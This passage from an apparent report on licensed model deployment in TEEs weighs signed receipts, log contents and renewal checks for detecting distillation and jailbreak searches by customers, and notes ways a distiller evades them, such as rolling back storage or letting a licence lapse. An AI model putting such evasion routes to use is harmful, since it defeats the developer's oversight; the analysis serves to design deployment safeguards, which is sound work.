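The developer has to be sure that the log is complete. Das discusses a separate proposal for signed receipts that would help. For each exchange, the TEE would sign a statement of which model ran, along with hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, and any change to the text produces a completely different hash. The receipts would be numbered consecutively, so the developer would see a gap if the customer removed one.

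Das criticises receipts because they record an event but can't stop it, so the user still gets the answer when a receipt is missing. Tying receipts to renewal would give them some force, since a customer with gaps in its log wouldn't get the next key. The software would have to keep the receipt numbers in storage that can't be rolled back, or the customer could restore an old state and reuse the same numbers.

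What the developer learns depends on what the customer is willing to reveal:

| What the log contains | What the developer could detect | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Totals per hour | Unusually heavy use, or use at odd times | Very little |
| Hashes of each exchange | The same prompt sent many times | Little, though someone could confirm a guess at a short, predictable prompt |
| Flags, with the type of harm | A jailbreak search | The existence of sensitive work, such as a hospital's questions about poisons |
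| Full text | Most of what a hosted provider could see | The confidentiality it bought the system for |

Recording only prompt hashes and query totals misses distillation almost entirely. Ten thousand variations on one prompt would each have a different hash, and the extra queries would not stand out in a bank's ordinary traffic. To detect distillation, the developer has to see the text or have a program examine it.

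That program could run inside the TEE and report only a verdict, much as automated systems in Anthropic's newer scheme examine logs in the customer's own cloud account. Here, though, the verdict would have to go to the developer, because the customer is the suspect. A customer could reasonably ask what the program looks for, but the answer would also be useful to a distiller. If the customer is a ministry that does secret work, even a one-word verdict would send information out of a building designed to contain it.

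Reading the log only at renewal also delays detection. With a 30-day licence, a distiller can collect up to 26 billion tokens before anyone reads the log, which is most of what the 16 million exchanges would require at the length assumed here. With a one-year licence, it can collect 12 times as many. Shorter licences reduce this exposure but require more frequent visits or connections, and an air-gapped customer may have chosen the product to avoid both. A distiller that already has what it wanted can also avoid inspection by keeping the log and letting the licence lapse.
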